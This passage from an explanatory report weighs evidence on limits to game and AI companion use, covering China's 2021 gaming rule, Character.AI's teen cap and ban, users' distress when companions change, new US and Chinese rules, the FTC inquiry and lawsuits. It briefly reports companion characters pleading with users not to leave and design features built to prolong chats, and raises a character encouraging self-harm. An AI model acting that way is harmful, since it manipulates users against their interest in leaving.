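Surveys of young people have produced a different result. Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, compared high-school students under 18, whom the 2021 rule covered, with exempt students aged 18 and 19. Both groups lived through the same pandemic and school closures, so a change seen only in the younger students is more likely to be due to the rule.

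According to a manuscript version of Wang's study, minors' internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day relative to older students' use. Minors had averaged 259 minutes a day before the rule. The share who played games fell by 10 or 11 percentage points, from 58%. The surveys each covered fewer than 1,000 students, and minors who had broken the rule had a reason to hide it. But a fall of nearly an hour a day would be hard to explain by dishonesty alone, because the question was about all internet use and the rule restricted only gaming.

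Wang found no clear sign that students used the time to study, and no improvement in their grades or physical health. There were hints that their mental well-being got slightly worse. Five months after the rule began, 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou took a practice university entrance exam, and their scores showed no reliable benefit either. The government introduced the rule to protect children's physical and mental health. On this evidence, the rule reduced use but did not achieve that purpose, at least in the short run.

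Younger children also reported playing less. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of nearly 11. About 94% said they complied with the 2021 rule, and their average playing time fell from 60 minutes a day to 44. That is still about five hours a week, two more than the law allows. The children may have spent the extra time on offline games, which the rule doesn't cover, or some may have complied less than they claimed.

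Yang and colleagues followed 459 rural adolescents for a year. Among those who scored as addicted to their smartphones, gaming went from 3.5 hours a week to 2.6, and among the rest it went from 2.7 to 2.4. These declines are weak evidence that the stricter rule reduced gaming, because the study had no comparison group and its first questionnaires went out in September 2021, when the rule was already in force. People with unusually high addiction scores also tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between.

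Children may have spent some of the time they saved on other apps. In a second paper, *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang used estimates of iPhone app downloads and revenue and found that after the 2021 rule, games lost users, social media and e-books gained them, and education apps declined. The estimates cover people of all ages, and use is inferred partly from spending, so they are a rough guide. If the survey is accurate and total internet use fell by nearly an hour, children can't have moved all the time they saved to other apps.

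South Korea used a curfew instead of a daily cap, barring under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 am from 2011 to 2021. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of survey data suggesting that the curfew didn't reduce playing time. Children could still play earlier in the day under the curfew, whereas China's 2021 rule bans play outside its permitted hour.

### Character.AI's cap and ban

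Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of such chat a day, and it planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). It also introduced a new system for checking users' ages.

A two-hour cap affects few people but can remove a large share of the hours. In the imaginary app described earlier, where 1,000 people spend 1,000 hours in a day, 60 of them chat for four hours and ten for eight. Stopping everyone at two hours would affect only those 70 people but cut total use by 18%. Character.AI's cap lasted less than four weeks before the ban replaced it, so there was little time to learn whether it had this effect.

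Character.AI replaced open chat for teenagers with Stories, in which users pick characters and make choices within a structured plot. Teenagers can also still use other parts of the app. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that safety advocates were unconvinced. A story is more likely to end than an open chat, but a teenager who enjoys one can start another.

The ban didn't keep everyone out. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* says the company enforced its age limits weakly, because users could easily give a false age, and reports anecdotes of young people still getting in. Others left for apps with fewer restrictions. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), some went to large uncensored platforms and others to small ones whose developers hoped to attract them.

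None of these accounts includes numbers. Suppose that, of 100 teenagers who used Character.AI every day, 50 stopped using companions, 25 lied about their age and 25 moved to another app. Total hours would have halved, yet a reporter could easily find dozens of teenagers for whom the ban had failed. Aura could measure the ban's effect by using its monitoring software to follow the same children's AI use before and after November 2025, but the data in its two published studies of AI use end before the ban.

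### Distress when a companion changes

Reducing use can also hurt people who are attached to a character. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company changed or ended a companion people were using. The cases include the restrictions on Character.AI's teenage users, Replika's removal of erotic role-play and the closure of several apps.

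For 19 of these cases, the researchers examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software checked each one for signs of anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and other distress. To allow for wider trends, the researchers tracked three forums that the changes shouldn't have affected, such as one about films.

After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. These are relative increases, so if 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain enough that the true change could have been zero.

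Suicidal language increased more when a company removed or restricted something that supported the relationship, such as a character or a kind of conversation. Loneliness rose more when users got no practical help, such as a way to export their chats. Some of the distress faded within the two weeks.

The study may exaggerate the usual effect, because it listed most kinds of change only when there was a record of users reacting badly. The software may also have misclassified dramatic complaints about an update as signs of illness. Do and colleagues measured what people wrote, not their health or hours of use, and didn't report a separate result for teenagers on Character.AI. Still, a company that plans to cut off heavy users has good reason to do it gradually.

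Companies often restrict use for reasons other than safety. In seven of the 30 cases, companies limited how much people could chat or how much of their history they could keep, and in five of those seven the reasons were commercial. Chai, for instance, tested showing users only the last 14 days of their chats.

### What the new rules require

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours during continuing use to take a break and that it isn't human. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. Companies must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that they aren't talking to a human, but don't have to suggest a break.

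Someone who uses Character.AI for the average 75 to 80 minutes a day would never see the second New York notice, which appears after three hours. The notice is also based on the assumption that people need to be told what they are talking to. In the posts collected for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, users knew that their companions were artificial and still felt guilt, obligation and grief.

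An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final law therefore allows companies to use affection levels and daily rewards, as long as the reminder appears.

China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The draft would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and bar companies from making it a design goal to addict users or replace their social contact. Companies offering emotional companionship would also have to give users an easy way to leave and not obstruct them when they tried to go. That last rule would cover the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit.

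In Europe, regulators have concentrated on social media. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok can respond before any final decision. The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design more widely. In January 2026 the British government said it would consult on restricting features such as streaks and endless scrolling for children.

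These rules work in different ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Kind of measure | Example | Evidence that it shortens use |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | California's break notice | Little direct evidence for companion apps |
| Limit that users set themselves | The social media experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song | Use fell by 16% in a randomised trial |
| Compulsory time limit | China's 2021 gaming rule | Minors reported less gaming and internet use |
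| Ban on a feature | China's draft rule against obstructing exits | Pleas at a goodbye added about a minute in experiments |
| Age limit | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | Anecdotes of evasion and migration, but no measured hours |

Limits that users set themselves are the best-tested measure in the table, and the one lawmakers have used least. They only help people who want them, but they don't require a company to know anybody's age. A ban on pleas would probably save very little time, though it would stop a practice that many users find unpleasant.

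### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

Regulators have had to make rules without seeing the companies' data. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI to answer questions about their companion products. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required each company to describe any link it had drawn between revenue and measures of engagement, and to give monthly revenue by source and age group. Each company also had to list features that were designed to make chats longer or more frequent, or that had done so whatever their purpose. The answers could help show whether long use pays, what companies intended and what their own tests found.

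The FTC also asked for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of the minutes users spent per day and per month, by age group. Only the heaviest 5% of users exceed the 95th percentile. These figures would be far more informative than the averages companies publish, but they could still miss the most extreme use. In the imaginary app, the 95th percentile is four hours, so the figures wouldn't reveal the ten people who chat for eight hours.

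The public may never see the figures for any one company, because under the order the commission will report confidential commercial information only in combined or anonymous form.

### What the lawsuits have established

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, and a jury can decide whether a design harmed someone. Most of the cases against companion apps and game companies haven't reached either stage or were about something other than long use.

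| Case | Stage | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia against Character.AI | Settlement | Her son's death after months of chats |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI | Allegation | Characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals |
| FTC against Epic Games and Cognosphere | Settlements | Purchases, children's data and loot box odds |
| Families against Roblox | Mostly allegations | Adults who used the platform to reach children |
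| A young woman against Meta and YouTube | Verdict for her | Addictive design of social media |

Garcia settled, so no jury decided whether Character.AI's design caused her son's death. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* mentions Pennsylvania's case, which is about what characters told people rather than how long they kept people talking. Character.AI's bankruptcy makes a verdict less likely, because bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company.

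Some families have accused Roblox and other game makers of designing their games to addict children. These are allegations, but they relate more directly to long use than the better-known suits against Roblox, which concern grooming and sexual exploitation.

The most relevant verdict concerns social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she became addicted to them as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

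The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial cause of harm to one person, not how social media affects the average child. The verdict also concerned feeds of posts and videos, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot's follow-up questions or a game's daily rewards are addictive. But it shows other companies that a jury may hold them responsible for a product's design as well as its content, which gives them a financial reason to reconsider features that prolong use.

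### Objections to limits

Privacy is the most practical objection to age limits. To keep children out, a company has to check the ages of adults too. Character.AI's announcement of an age limit immediately raised questions about how it would check ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Some Reddit users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* objected to face scans.

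Software that guesses ages from behaviour is less intrusive, but it makes mistakes. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 50 of them under 18, and the software flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It will flag 45 minors and about 48 adults, so more than half of the people who then have to show an identity document or scan their face will be adults. It will also miss five minors. A company can reduce the intrusion by deleting the documents straight after the check, or avoid it altogether by offering the same reminders and limits to users of every age.

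**Free speech** is a stronger objection to rules about what a character may say than to time limits. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined, at that early stage, to accept that Character.AI's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The settlement left the question open. A ban on guilt-inducing farewells would restrict particular words, so a company could plausibly challenge it. A daily cap applies whatever the character says, although it still limits how much people can read.

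**Lost benefits** matter most when a ban is total. Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* (2026), an article about the research in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, argues that Character.AI's ban also ended creative and playful uses. A teenager who wrote stories with a character for 20 minutes a day lost as much access as one who chatted all night. Some users in *A Responsive Present* supported limits for minors but thought sudden, complete bans did harm.

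A time limit would answer much of this objection, because it still allows light use. But a character could harm a teenager in ten minutes, for example by encouraging self-harm, and a limit wouldn't prevent that. Supporters of the ban can therefore argue that Character.AI's problem was the content of the chats, which a time limit would not have fixed.

The objection that users will move to less careful apps is the hardest to answer without better data. A rule that covers the whole industry should work better than restraint by one company, but regulators may struggle to enforce it on very small companies. Zendle and colleagues make the same point about China, where the games in their data probably came from tens of thousands of companies.

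Users who move to small companion apps may also spend less time on them but face more danger. These apps are often worse products, and people may soon get bored with them. But a teenager who spends 20 minutes a day on an app like Seewa, whose developer can read users' chats, may be at greater risk than one who spends an hour a day on a better-run platform.
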